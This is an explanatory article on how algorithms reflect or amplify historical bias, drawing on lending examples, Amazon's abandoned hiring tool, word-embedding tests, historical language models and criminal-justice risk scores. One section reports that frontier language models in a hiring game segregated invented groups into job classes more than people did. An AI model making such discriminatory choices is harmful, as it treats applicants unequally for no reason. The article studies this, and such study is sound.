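# Reflection and Amplification of Historical Bias in Algorithmic Decision-Making

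## How past decisions become training data

Algorithmic bias occurs when computer systems produce unequal or unfair results for people of different races, sexes or other groups. Much of it comes from the data used to train these systems. Banks, employers, courts and hospitals keep records of their decisions, and they now use software that finds patterns in those records and applies them to new cases. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn in a similar way from books, web pages and other writing. If the old decisions or writing treated groups unequally, the software can carry that inequality into new decisions and sometimes increase it.

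This worry is older than machine learning. Joseph Weizenbaum built one of the first computer systems for Bank of America in the early 1950s. He later argued that computerised banking lets large institutions reinforce their existing structures instead of changing them, according to Abeba Birhane's entry on algorithmic bias in the OECS, an encyclopedia of cognitive science. Bank lending is still a good place to study the process because nearly every step leaves a record.

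### From a paper file to a new decision

In a hypothetical case from 1994, Ana Reyes asks a bank for $8,000 to buy a delivery van. She fills in a form with her income, her job, how long she has held it and her address. A loan officer reads the form, talks to her for ten minutes and writes "declined" at the bottom. The officer may have had a good reason, but he may also have used a rule of thumb about her part of town, which the form has no space to record.

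Some years later, clerks type the old files into a database. Ana's application becomes one row that lists her income, months in job, postcode and the decision, but leaves out the conversation. Ten thousand such rows make up the bank's *training data*, meaning the records, text or images from which a model learns patterns. A *model* here is a formula that takes the facts about an applicant and returns a score.

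The bank must then choose a *label*, the recorded outcome that the model will learn to predict. If the label is the officer's decision, "approved" or "declined", the model will learn to imitate loan officers. Repayment is closer to what the bank cares about, but the bank never lent to Ana, so it doesn't know whether she would have repaid. This is the problem of selective labels, in which decision-makers observe everyone's characteristics but see outcomes only for the people they accepted. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) finds it in lending, admissions, healthcare and criminal justice. Leaving the rejected applicants out of the data does not solve the problem. In a constructed example in that paper, a model accepts only one type of applicant, so every recorded outcome is a success. Retraining on those cases alone drives the model's single parameter to the top of its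 permitted range, because there are no records of rejected applicants to counteract the successes.

Suppose the bank takes the easier option and uses the officers' decisions as labels. Training starts with arbitrary weights on each recorded fact, then repeatedly scores the old applications, compares the scores with the labels, and adjusts the weights to reduce the mismatch. If officers often turned down people from Ana's postcode at incomes that were high enough for approval elsewhere, a negative weight on that postcode reduces the error, so training produces one without anyone having to specify that officers distrusted the district.

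In 2026 Ben Ortiz applies online from Ana's old street. The model scores him 0.46, below the bank's approval threshold of 0.5, and the bank refuses him within a second. The bank never asked about his ethnicity, but in this city the postcode is a *proxy*, a recorded feature that stands in for something else, in this case membership of a *protected group*. A protected group is made up of people who share a trait, such as race or sex, on which the law restricts discrimination. Ben's refusal then becomes a new row in the bank's data. If the bank retrains its model on rows like his, it creates a *feedback loop*, in which a system's outputs affect the data used to train it or its successor.

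In July 2025 the student lender Earnest Operations agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's allegations about its lending practices, including that it had trained its models on "arbitrary, discretionary human decisions" (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). According to the settlement, *Assurance of Discontinuance*, Earnest's underwriters could in practice override a model's recommendation until 2018, with no written policy for exceptions, and their internal messages included discussions of individual underwriters' biases. Earnest then allegedly designed its model for new student loans, at least in part, to replicate its past decisions on refinancing loans.

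The Office also objected that until September 2017 the refinancing model gave weight to the average default rate at an applicant's college, which it said was more likely to penalise Black and Hispanic applicants than White ones. This is an allegation of *disparate impact*, a legal theory under which a neutral rule can be unlawful because it harms one protected group more than others. Earnest denies all of the allegations and settled without a trial, so the case illustrates how a lender might come to copy its own past discretion but does not prove that Earnest did.

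### Three sources of bias in the data

The term "biased data" is too vague to act on. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) identifies six sources of harm, three of which concern the data, across the life of a system from data collection to everyday use.

*Historical bias* is unequal treatment or conditions in the past that show up even in accurate, representative data. Suresh and Guttag give the example of an image search for "CEO". Women headed 5% of Fortune 500 companies in 2018, so results in which 5% of the pictures showed women would have been accurate. Deciding whether the search should return those results requires a value judgment. At the invented bank, the equivalent is an accurate record of low incomes in a district where employers had long refused to hire.

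Unrepresentative samples are a separate problem. ImageNet, a set of 1.2 million labelled pictures widely used to train image classifiers, took about 45% of them from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Classifiers trained on it did worse at categories such as "bridegroom" when the photograph came from Pakistan or India. Even a proportional sample can lead to worse results for minorities, because a group that makes up 5% of the population supplies only 5% of the examples.

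Bias can also enter the data when outcomes are badly measured. Police and courts have no direct record of who commits crimes, so builders of risk scores use arrests as a proxy. Where police patrol minority neighbourhoods more heavily, the same conduct leads to more arrests. A bank would have the same problem if one branch telephoned late payers before recording a default while another recorded it on the thirty-first day. Purely random error does less harm because, with enough data, the model's parameters converge to those that correct measurement would have given, but more data does not remove error that differs between groups.

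Collecting more data about a group does not correct biased labels, as Suresh and Guttag show with a story about two engineers. One has a smile detector that misses more women's smiles than men's, and she improves it by collecting more photographs of women. Her colleague has a model that rates women as less suitable job candidates. He also collects more records of women, but the model does not improve because its labels are ratings that people gave to candidates, and the new records contain the same kind of ratings.

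In their notation, a sampling function *s* picks the people who enter the dataset, and two measuring functions, *r* and *t*, turn those people's real characteristics and outcomes into recorded features and labels. Collecting more data changes only *s*. Historical bias and measurement bias enter through *r* and *t*, so a larger sample has the same biases.

Suresh and Guttag say that the categories overlap. Ana's label, "declined", accurately records the officer's decision but is a poor measure of whether Ana would have repaid. How we categorize the fault therefore depends on what we take the label to represent.

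Whether a dataset contains historical bias depends partly on a judgement about the world. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) defines historical bias as a case where some variable relevant to the task depends on a sensitive characteristic "but in principle it should not". No test run on the dataset can determine whether that dependence should exist. People who believe that groups start with equal potential will see a gap in recorded incomes as the result of past injustice, while people who think the records fairly reflect what people are like will see the same gap as a legitimate reason to treat the groups differently.

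*A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI 'Bias' for Legal Practice* (Emory and Grossman, 2026) separates statistical bias, meaning inaccuracy in a model or its data, from discriminatory bias, meaning unfair treatment of protected groups. The distinction is useful, but the paper also claims that all discriminatory bias is necessarily statistical bias. Historical bias is hard to reconcile with that claim, because a model can describe an unjust state of affairs without error.

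### Two problems and a choice of baseline

A *disparity* is a measured difference between groups in outcomes, scores or descriptions. For example, if a bank's archive records that officers approved 60% of majority applicants and 40% of minority applicants, the disparity is 20 percentage points. The reflection problem occurs when a system's outputs have about the same disparity as the data it learned from. The amplification problem occurs when the outputs, or the data they later produce, have a larger disparity than the original data.

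*BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), a paper on software that scores the work of students who are learning English, turns the comparison into a subtraction:

BiasAmp = Δ(model) − Δ(data)

Here Δ is the gap between the groups, first in the model's predictions and then in the labelled data. The model has amplified the gap if the result is above zero, preserved it if the result is near zero, and narrowed or reversed it if the result is below zero. If the bank's model approves 65% of majority applicants and 35% of minority applicants, its gap is 30 points and BiasAmp is 10.

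Whether a model amplifies bias always depends on the baseline it is compared with. That baseline could be the training data, the loan officers the model would replace, or the people who would in fact repay. With hypothetical figures for each baseline, the three comparisons give three different verdicts on the same model.

| Baseline | Majority rate | Minority rate | Gap | The model's 30-point gap is |
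|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past decisions in the training data | 60% approved | 40% approved | 20 points | 10 points wider |
| Loan officers now at work | 70% approved | 30% approved | 40 points | 10 points narrower |
| Applicants who would repay | 80% | 80% | 0 points | 30 points wider |

A bank could truthfully advertise this model as fairer than its staff, even though it is less fair than its data. Most people care about the third row, but it is usually the hardest to fill in, because of selective labels in lending and the reliance on arrest data in criminal justice. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) point out in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* that there are reliable figures for who gets arrested but not for who commits crimes.

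Most published findings of bias amplification use the training data as their baseline. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai describe an example from lending, an earlier study by Khern-am-nuai and Leying Zou. It trained a common type of model on American mortgage applications from 2019, with the lenders' approvals and denials as labels. Black applicants already fared worse in the data, and the model increased that bias by over 13%. The study compares the model with the lenders' past decisions, so it doesn't show which applicants would have kept up their payments.

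The result depends on the arithmetic as well as the baseline. *BRIDGE the Gap* subtracts one gap from another, whereas Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, writing on criminal justice, divide one group's rate of favourable outcomes by the other's. The two methods can give conflicting results. If the invented bank cut its approval rate from 60% to 30% for majority applicants and from 40% to 15% for minority applicants, the gap would shrink from 20 points to 15, but a minority applicant's chance of approval would fall from two-thirds of a majority applicant's to half.

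*A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026), which examines a language model for medical text, uses "amplification" in another sense. It counts a finding as amplification when the model's difference between groups is in the opposite direction from the difference in the clinical notes. The *BRIDGE the Gap* formula would give such a reversal a negative value, meaning the opposite of amplification.

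A baseline can also mislead when it doesn't match the task the system is given. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) compared the share of men and women in images generated by Stable Diffusion with the share in its training images for each occupation. At first the generator seemed to exaggerate the imbalance considerably. But the training captions often stated a person's gender, while the researchers' prompts did not. After they accounted for such differences, the amplification fell drastically. The size of a reported amplification is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what was compared.

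The baseline can also change over time. *Fairness in AI and Its Long-Term Implications on Society* (2023) describes a hiring model whose choices become part of the next model's training data. If each model widens the gap a little, the next starts from a wider gap. Each model might look nearly harmless when compared only with its own training data. The total increase shows only in comparison with the records from before the first model.

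### Where the distinction comes from

Several authors distinguish reflection from amplification, and it is unclear who coined the terms. Friedman and Nissenbaum published an early, related scheme in 1996, which Birhane's entry in the OECS describes. They divided bias in computer systems into preexisting bias, which comes from social institutions and practices; technical bias, which comes from technical constraints; and emergent bias, which arises in use. Preexisting bias is roughly what a system reflects, and the other two are ways it might add bias.

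Xiang (2024), who leads work on AI ethics at Sony, asks in *Mirror, Mirror, on the Wall, Who's the Fairest of Them All?* how to build AI that does not "reflect, entrench, and amplify societal biases". Her first remedy is data curation, which covers choosing, removing, reweighting, rewriting or adding training data before training begins. She compares AI to a mirror. A globally representative dataset removes the warp, she writes, but an accurate reflection of an unequal society is still unflattering. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai measure the difference between reflecting bias and amplifying it, and set out to show that common models worsen the bias in their data rather than just replicate it.

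*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues that effects in language models' outputs are typically stronger than in both the training data and the people who wrote it. It also describes biases with no evident source in the data. In selection tasks, models have developed preferences between social groups that were new to them, even though the experimenters had controlled the candidates' real quality. Neither "reflection" nor "amplification" describes this well, because there was no earlier disparity to copy or enlarge. Cleaner records of the past would not obviously prevent it.

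## Reflection: reproducing the pattern in the data

A system reflects its training data when the disparity in its outputs has about the same size and direction as the disparity in the data, so that BiasAmp is close to zero. How close depends on the number of applicants tested. Suppose the invented bank, whose archive has a 20-point gap in approvals, tests its model on 500 applicants from each group. Chance will typically move the measured gap by about three points, so a gap of 22 points is consistent with reflection, but a gap of 30 points is hard to explain as reflection plus chance.

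The definition concerns groups, so a model can reflect a disparity without copying individual decisions. It might approve 60% of majority applicants and 40% of minority applicants, as the loan officers did, but choose different people within each group. The definition also does not specify what caused the disparity or whether it was fair.

### How an accurate model can reproduce injustice

Suppose the bank received 1,000 applications from the north of the city, where all the applicants belong to the majority, and 1,000 from the south, where they all belong to the minority. The two halves have the same distribution of incomes. In each half, 600 applicants earn more than $30,000, and 400 of those earn more than $36,000. The officers approved northerners who earned more than $30,000 but approved southerners only if they earned more than $36,000, so the approval rates were 60% in the north and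 40% in the south.

The bank kept every application, so its archive is representative, and the clerks entered every figure correctly. The model finds both cut-offs from income and postcode and matches all 2,000 decisions. It will also match the next 2,000 if the officers keep to their rule. The bank can truthfully report 100% accuracy, even though the model rejects 200 southerners it would have approved if they lived in the north. The accuracy test doesn't detect this because it counts the officers' decisions as correct.

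Real models make mistakes, but a model can reproduce the average without matching every decision. Say that it is calibrated within each group, meaning that among the people in a group whom it scores at 0.7, the officers approved 70%, and so on for every other score. Then:

average score in a group = officers' approval rate in that group

The gap in average scores therefore equals the gap in the data, but the gap in final decisions may be larger or smaller, depending on where the bank sets its approval threshold.

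### Real differences caused by past injustice

Besides the officers' double standard, a model can reflect real differences that past injustice caused between groups, or associations in the language people use.

To see the effect of real differences, suppose the bank's officers were fair and the bank trains its model on repayment, but for decades the city's largest employer refused to hire minority workers. Minority families therefore have less in savings, so a broken van or a hospital bill more often leads to a missed payment. In the bank's records, 12% of minority borrowers default, compared with 6% of majority borrowers.

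Those figures are correct, and so is a model that predicts them. Nobody at the bank has treated anyone unfairly, but minority applicants now face higher interest rates or refusals because of the employer's discrimination. Retraining the officers would change nothing, and neither would a better label, since repayment is already the outcome the bank cares about. It is disputed whether any accurate predictor could avoid carrying such differences forward.

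### Amazon's hiring tool

The best-known example of software that learned from a company's past hiring is a tool that Amazon built and then abandoned. Dastin (2018) reported this for Reuters in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, relying on five anonymous sources familiar with the project.

Amazon began the work in 2014 and set up a team in Edinburgh that grew to about a dozen people. The team built 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, and trained them to recognise some 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. The tool rated applicants from one to five stars. According to one of Dastin's sources, people at Amazon wanted to feed in 100 résumés, get back the best five and hire those candidates.

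The models learned from résumés that Amazon had received over ten years, most of them from men. By 2015 the company had realised that the tool was not rating candidates for software and other technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. It marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and downgraded graduates of two women's colleges. It gave little weight to skills common among applicants, such as writing computer code, and favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, including "executed" and "captured".

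Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral to these terms, but Dastin's sources said the programs might still sort candidates in other discriminatory ways. With 50,000 terms available, a model has many possible proxies for sex.

Besides being biased, the tool often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and its results were close to random. Executives lost hope in the project, and Amazon disbanded the team by the start of 2017. The company kept a much reduced version for chores such as removing duplicate candidate profiles, and one source said a new team in Edinburgh was trying again with a focus on diversity.

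It is uncertain how much harm the tool did. Amazon said its recruiters never used it "to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. Dastin's sources said recruiters looked at the rankings but did not rely solely on them.

Amazon's hiring tool is weaker evidence that software learns the prejudice of past recruiters than people often assume, because Dastin does not say what label the models were trained to predict. In an American Civil Liberties Union article, *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, Goodman argues that software looking for résumés similar to those in its training data is virtually certain to reproduce the existing workforce. If Amazon's tool worked like that, the shortage of women among past applicants would be enough to explain its discrimination against women, even if recruiters had judged every applicant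 fairly.

If the models instead learned to distinguish successful applicants from rejected ones, a shortage of women would not by itself make "women's" count against an applicant. The word would get a negative weight only if applicants who used it had succeeded less often than otherwise similar applicants, which would suggest that the bias came from the recruiters.

It is also unclear whether Amazon's tool reproduced the gap between men and women in the company's past decisions, which would be reflection in the strict sense, or widened it. Telling which would require comparing that gap with the one in the tool's ratings, and Dastin's report gives neither figure.

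### Associations in language

Language models can pick up associations from the way people write, even without a column of past decisions to copy. Researchers first measured this systematically in *word embeddings*, which represent each word as a list of numbers. Training gives similar lists to words that appear in similar contexts, such as "nurse" and "doctor". The standard measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists, treated as vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction.

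In 2017, Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan introduced the Word Embedding Association Test. They modelled it on the Implicit Association Test, in which people press keys to sort words into categories as fast as they can. People tend to be quicker when two categories they already associate, such as flowers and pleasant words, share a key.

The embedding version replaces reaction time with closeness. For each name, the researcher calculates:

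s(name) = average closeness to pleasant words − average closeness to unpleasant words

A name with an average closeness of 0.30 to the pleasant words and 0.20 to the unpleasant ones scores 0.10. The researcher compares the average scores of two sets of names, such as those common among White Americans and those common among Black Americans. To check whether the difference could be due to chance, the researcher uses a computer to shuffle the names between the two sets many times and count how often a difference at least as large appears.

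*Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) reports that embeddings built from large public collections such as Wikipedia and Google News consistently reproduced the human biases. Caliskan and colleagues concluded that text contains "recoverable and accurate imprints of our historic biases" (quoted in *Considerations for the Interpretation of Bias Measures of Word Embeddings*, 2019). *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) used a larger set of emotional words and again found that European-American names were closer to the pleasant words than African-American names were. It found no clear difference of this kind between men's and women's names, so the method does not find bias in every comparison.

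*Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) objects that the test mixes explicit bias, which people openly express, with implicit bias, which they may not be aware of. A newspaper archive contains both. The test also compares embeddings with people's reaction times. Because reaction times and the strength of associations in text are different quantities, the test is good evidence that the associations run in the same direction but cannot show that they are equally strong.

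Such associations can be harder to detect in later language models. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* that models can pass direct tests for prejudice but still show bias on implicit tests, as can people who sincerely believe in equality.

*Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (November 2026) gave seven models a word-association test on Straattaal, a Dutch street language that draws on several immigrant languages. Every model linked Straattaal words with names that suggest a migration background, and standard Dutch words with names that don't. The effect was strongest in larger and newer models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, and minimal in Qwen3-30B. When the prompts explicitly named the language varieties and ethnic backgrounds, the larger models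 scored close to the maximum of 1. Some of this association is probably accurate, since Straattaal developed in ethnically mixed neighbourhoods. A model that has learned this fact may score as highly as one that has learned a stereotype.

### Models trained only on old text

A chatbot's attitudes are hard to trace to their source because its training data comes from many periods and its developers have usually trained it further to behave acceptably. One way to look for the source is to change the training data and see whether the attitudes change too.

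*Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books* (Madhusudan, Morabito and colleagues, 2025) examines bias in 593 works of fiction published between 1950 and 2019 by further training existing language models on the books of one decade at a time. The share of responses that portrayed women in leadership roles rose from 8% with books from the 1950s to 22% with books from the 2010s. Newer books did not always produce less bias, as negative portrayals of Islam rose from 26% to 38% in the 2000s. The paper attributes the differences mainly to the books, but the models had already been trained on modern text.

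Historical language models avoid that problem because they are trained from scratch only on text written before a cutoff date. Three of the largest are talkie, Ranke-4B and TypewriterLM.

| Model | Parameters | Training text | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens of English | End of 1930 |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens | Several versions, from 1913 to 1946 |
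| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens of English | 1913 |

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a collection of books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law. The collection stops at the end of 1930 because American copyright has expired on works up to that date. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) presents TypewriterLM, which gets almost 98% of its text from books in Harvard's library. The rest includes parliamentary debates and proceedings of the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court.

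The developers of all three expect their models to have old-fashioned views. Levine and colleagues warn that talkie's outputs may offend because they reflect the values of its training texts. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth write in *History LLMs* that models like their Ranke-4B reproduce the beliefs and moral judgements of their period more reliably than modern models told to play a part, but give no figures for those attitudes. Luo and colleagues measured TypewriterLM's knowledge and language skills but not its social attitudes.

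The most useful measurement so far comes from *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026), which tested talkie on 12 moral topics taken from old opinion polls. The researchers turned each poll question into an unfinished sentence. For example, a 1936 question about whether a married woman should earn money if her husband could support her became a statement about such a woman taking a job, with a blank for the verdict. They asked talkie for a one-word verdict and then a reason, 25 times per topic. On most topics, they used the most common verdict.

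Talkie and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took opposite sides on 10 of the 12 topics. On interracial marriage, talkie's verdict was "unsuccessful", on the grounds that racial differences are "hostile to harmony in marriage". These answers fit the idea that a model's attitudes come from its training text, but the contrast may be exaggerated. Yakura and colleagues deliberately chose contested questions, some of them because public opinion had moved a long way. GPT-5.5 also declined to take a side in 94 of 300 early attempts, so the researchers made it choose.

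They also compared talkie with the earliest available poll results on eight of the topics, and the majority view matched on five. This is weak evidence of agreement, since coin tosses would match at least five of eight polls more than a third of the time. The polls are also too late for a proper test, because Gallup began polling in 1935, after talkie's text ends, and some of the questions date from the 1960s.

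Even a perfect match with the text would not show what the public believed in 1930, because people who could write, publish and have their work preserved left far more text than everyone else. Yakura and colleagues therefore treat talkie as an extension of the surviving written record, not a stand-in for the people of its time.

Other researchers have been harsher about talkie. *Kirekesztő, rasszista és szexista lett a levéltári anyagokon betanított mesterséges intelligencia* (2026), an article in the Hungarian history magazine Múlt-kor, reports that an analysis by Jacob Polay, Chloë Farr and Jessica Jack found serious methodological and historical distortions in the model. The headline calls talkie exclusionary, racist and sexist.

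### What may have leaked in

This evidence is less reliable if text from after the cutoff gets into the training data. That can happen when a library catalogue gives the wrong date or a later edition adds an introduction. An earlier version of talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list his New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter version has some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany, according to Levine and colleagues.

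Luo and colleagues tested several historical models on events from after their cutoffs. The version of talkie trained for conversation gave correct information about 0.9% of them, and the best version of TypewriterLM did so for at most 0.6%. These figures are low partly because the models are weak: that version of TypewriterLM could describe only about a fifth of the events from before its cutoff. Luo and colleagues traced one leak, about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to a journal or series that began before 1913. The library record gave the year of the first volume, so the filter let later volumes through. They warn that later social values may have entered the same way, and that these are harder to find than a wrong date because someone has to prompt the model for relevant answers and judge them.

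Talkie's conversational training is a second source of modern influence. Levine and colleagues first trained it on question-and-answer pairs made from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and similar works. They then used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge its answers and trained talkie towards those that scored better. Finally, they trained it on conversations between talkie and another Claude model. They acknowledge that AI feedback inevitably makes talkie's behaviour less true to its period. After this training, a smaller version answered in the bulleted style of a modern web article.

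It is unclear how much these leaks affect the moral verdicts, because Yakura and colleagues write in one place that the historical model has no instruction tuning (training that prepares a model for conversation) and in another that participants used an instruction-tuned version. Either way, modern text and a modern judge would mostly push talkie towards modern attitudes. They are unlikely to have caused its disapproval of interracial marriage, unless Claude rewarded answers that fitted a present-day caricature of 1930. So the leaks are more likely to make talkie look less prejudiced than its sources.

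Two smaller projects support this reading. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) trained Polish models on text from 1800 to 1918, with no conversational training that could bring in a modern judge. After an extensive search, Kocur estimates that 0.04% to 0.38% of the collection is later text that came in through one of its two sources. The models still produce antisemitic statements. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) reports that a Classical Chinese model with a cutoff of 1840 reproduces its sources' views on women, ethnic groups and social rank.

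These models are strong evidence that old text alone can give a model old prejudices, but they do not yet establish reflection as defined here. To establish it, researchers would have to count how often the training text condemns, for example, interracial marriage and compare that share with the model's answers. Levine and colleagues have already built a fairer modern comparison than GPT-5.5, a "modern twin" of talkie with the same design and computing budget but trained on web pages. Comparing the twin's answers to the 12 questions with talkie's would avoid most of the differences between talkie and GPT-5.5 that are unrelated to the age of the text.

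### Biases about invented groups

If every bias in a model's outputs reflected its training data, the model would treat groups absent from that data equally. *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a hiring game that psychologists had designed for people. The player is a consultant in the fictional Toma City, whose residents come from four villages: Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. In each of 40 rounds, the player fills one vacancy from a pool of four applicants, one from each village, learns at once whether the hire succeeded, and earns a point if so.

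The jobs fall into four classes according to how much competence and warmth people associate with them. Doctors are high on both, lawyers on competence only, childcare aides on warmth only, and janitors on neither. Players do not know that every applicant has the same 90% chance of success in every job.

Wu and colleagues measured how far each group became confined to certain classes of job. They calculated the entropy of each group's hires across four classes, which is 2 bits if the hires are evenly spread and 0 if they are all in one class. The stratification index is 2 minus the average entropy, so it runs from 0 for an even spread to 2 for complete segregation. Fair random choices score about 0.25 rather than 0 because each group gets only about ten jobs per game, and these rarely divide evenly among the classes.

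| Player | Stratification index |
|---|---|
| Fair random choice | 0.25 |
| People | 0.84 |
| Frontier models of 2025, average | 1.39 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

The models segregated the groups even more than people did. Newer and larger models were worse than their predecessors. When neither model wrote out its reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4 scored more than eight times as high as the older Claude 3 Haiku.

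The likely explanation is that players stop exploring too soon. Suppose a model happens to choose a Tufa applicant for the first vacancy for a doctor. The hire will probably succeed, since nine in ten do. When a post for a professor comes up, the model has one good result for Tufa in that class of job and none for anyone else, so it picks Tufa again. Each success adds to Tufa's record, while the other groups never get a chance to build one. This habit doesn't lower the player's score, because every group is equally good, so the score doesn't reveal the problem.

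When Wu and colleagues cut the success rate to 10%, so that early choices usually failed, segregation generally fell, though by varying amounts. Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.31 when it reasoned in writing but 1.23 when it answered directly. A bonus for variety, which shrank each time the player hired from the same group for the same class of job, worked best. With this bonus, every model except Gemini segregated the groups less than random choice would have. Asking for fairness helped much less. Wu and colleagues caution that where groups' success rates actually differ, perhaps because of education, rewarding variety can reduce the number of successful hires.

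The bias could also have come from made-up names that resemble real ones, or from a model favouring whichever group is listed first. Either should put the same groups in the same jobs in every game. Wu and colleagues checked this with an index that is low when a group's jobs stay the same from game to game. The models averaged 0.52 and people 0.47, so the pairings mostly changed. However, Claude Sonnet 4 scored only 0.30 when it answered directly, and in that condition it was also one of the most segregating models. Some of its bias may therefore have come from associations it had before the game began.

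For the other models, the belief that Tufas make good doctors cannot have come from the training data. The habit of generalising about groups from a few cases still may have, since people do this and models learn from what people write. It is also possible that any system that tries to earn points will behave this way, and the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

These biases do not meet the definition of reflection because there was no earlier disparity to copy. They would still count as amplification under the BiasAmp formula, because the gap was zero in the data and large in the outputs.

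## Does all prediction carry past inequality forward?

The examples so far might suggest that the trouble lies in particular sets of records, and that better records or a better method would cure it. The legal scholar Sandra Mayson argues in *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019) that the trouble lies in prediction itself. Her subject is risk assessment in American criminal justice, where courts use scores to help decide whom to detain before trial and how to sentence the guilty. Her argument has three premises and a conclusion:

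1. Prediction finds patterns in past events and assumes that they will continue unless someone intervenes.
2. Because the past was racially unequal, the event of interest, such as arrest, appears in the records more often for Black people than for white people.
3. A method that projects those records forward accurately will predict the event more often for Black people.
4. Therefore, any accurate method of prediction will give racially unequal results.

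Human predictions also carry past inequality forward. A judge who detains a defendant because of a long arrest record is using the past to predict the future, but from memory and impressions instead of a database. Mayson compares the algorithm to a clear mirror and the judge to a cloudy one.

Premise 2 is well supported when the predicted event is arrest. In 2017, American police arrested Black people at least twice as often as white people, relative to population, for every category of crime except drunk driving, liquor violations and drunkenness. For murder and robbery, the rate was about seven times as high. Mayson considers two explanations for such gaps. Police may arrest one group more often for the same conduct, as they have for marijuana, which Black and white Americans use at about the same rate. Or the groups may commit some crimes at different rates because segregation and poverty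 have put them in different circumstances.

The right response depends on which explanation is true. If arrests are a distorted record of crime, a tool should predict a different outcome or not be used. If the record is accurate, any change to the data or the model that removes the gap will also make the predictions less accurate.

### Why the usual remedies fall short

Critics of risk assessment usually propose removing race from the inputs, equalising the outputs or abandoning algorithms. Mayson rejects all three.

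Removing race from a model's inputs can make its scores less accurate. When Mayson was a public defender in New Orleans, police there routinely arrested Black men for trivial things but rarely arrested white men. Three past arrests were therefore weak evidence that a Black man was dangerous but much stronger evidence that a white man was. A model without race as an input gives both men the same score, which is too high for the Black man and too low for the white man. Adding race would correct this. But if the predicted event is more common in one racial group, neither adding nor removing race can close the gap between the groups' scores, because whatever predicts the event will also be correlated with race.

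Equalising the outputs has drawbacks that are easy to miss. Mayson illustrates this with juvenile records in which 140 of every 1,000 Black juveniles and 40 of every 1,000 white juveniles were later rearrested for violent crime. Suppose a tool has the same error rates for both groups, wrongly flagging 10% of those who are not rearrested for violent crime and missing 80% of those who are.

| Per 1,000 juveniles | Black | White |
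|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flagged (10% of those not rearrested) | 86 | 96 |
| Missed (80% of those rearrested) | 112 | 32 |
| Total errors | 198 | 128 |

In Mayson's example, equal error rates produce many more errors among Black juveniles, mostly failures to predict a rearrest. Since most violent crime occurs between people of the same race, Black victims would suffer much of the resulting harm. Mayson chose the error rates for illustration, and other rates would give different totals, so the example shows only that equal error rates can burden groups unequally.

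Mayson also has a more abstract objection to equalising error rates. It might require a tool to label white defendants high-risk at a 15% chance of rearrest but Black defendants only at 25%, so two people with the same 20% chance would get different labels because of their race. Mayson thinks this defeats the purpose of measuring risk. She also thinks it makes no sense to demand equal treatment for people who will turn out to be law-abiding, since nobody knows who they are when the tool scores them. This objection is less convincing than the arithmetic, because whoever chooses the tool can estimate in advance how often it will wrongly flag people in each group, and can count that as a harm without knowing anyone's future.

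If courts abandoned algorithms, judges would still make predictions from the same criminal records, with their own biases added and less chance for anyone to check their reasoning. Mayson cites a study by Megan Stevenson, which found that Kentucky judges in rural, mostly white counties responded to risk scores differently from judges in urban counties with more Black residents, and that the new system mainly benefited white defendants. Mayson concedes that the evidence for algorithms is "not watertight". In one experiment, untrained people predicted reoffending nearly as well as COMPAS, a widely used commercial tool. A flawed algorithm can also do damage on a larger scale than a flawed judge.

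Mayson's alternative starts with the choice of what to predict. If serious crime is what matters but the data do not represent it fairly, she argues, courts should stop trying to predict it, not predict "any arrest" instead because arrests are easier to count. Where the data are good enough, she wants tools to measure risk as accurately as possible and courts to offer support, such as housing, job training or treatment, before they consider restraint.

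Mayson cites as one model a federal court programme in Philadelphia for people leaving prison with a medium to high risk of violent reoffending. Over eleven years, 15% of participants were rearrested or had their parole revoked, compared with 35.8% of similar people who did not enrol. The figures come from the judges who run the programme, and Mayson once volunteered for it. People who enrol may also be more determined to stay out of prison than people who don't.

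### When biased searches make a group look safer

Premise 2 is that if the past was unequal, the records are unequal in the same direction. The economists Rambachan and Roth (2020) show in *Bias In, Bias Out?* that this is not always true.

Suppose police stop 1,000 Black drivers and 1,000 white drivers. They search 100 of the Black drivers and find contraband on 10, and they search 50 of the white drivers and find contraband on 7. A model trained only on the searched drivers will predict a lower risk for Black drivers (10%, compared with 14% for white drivers). A model trained on all 2,000 drivers, with unsearched drivers counted as carrying nothing, will predict a higher risk for Black drivers (1.0%, compared with 0.7%). The same police records can therefore make either group look riskier, depending on which drivers the developer includes.

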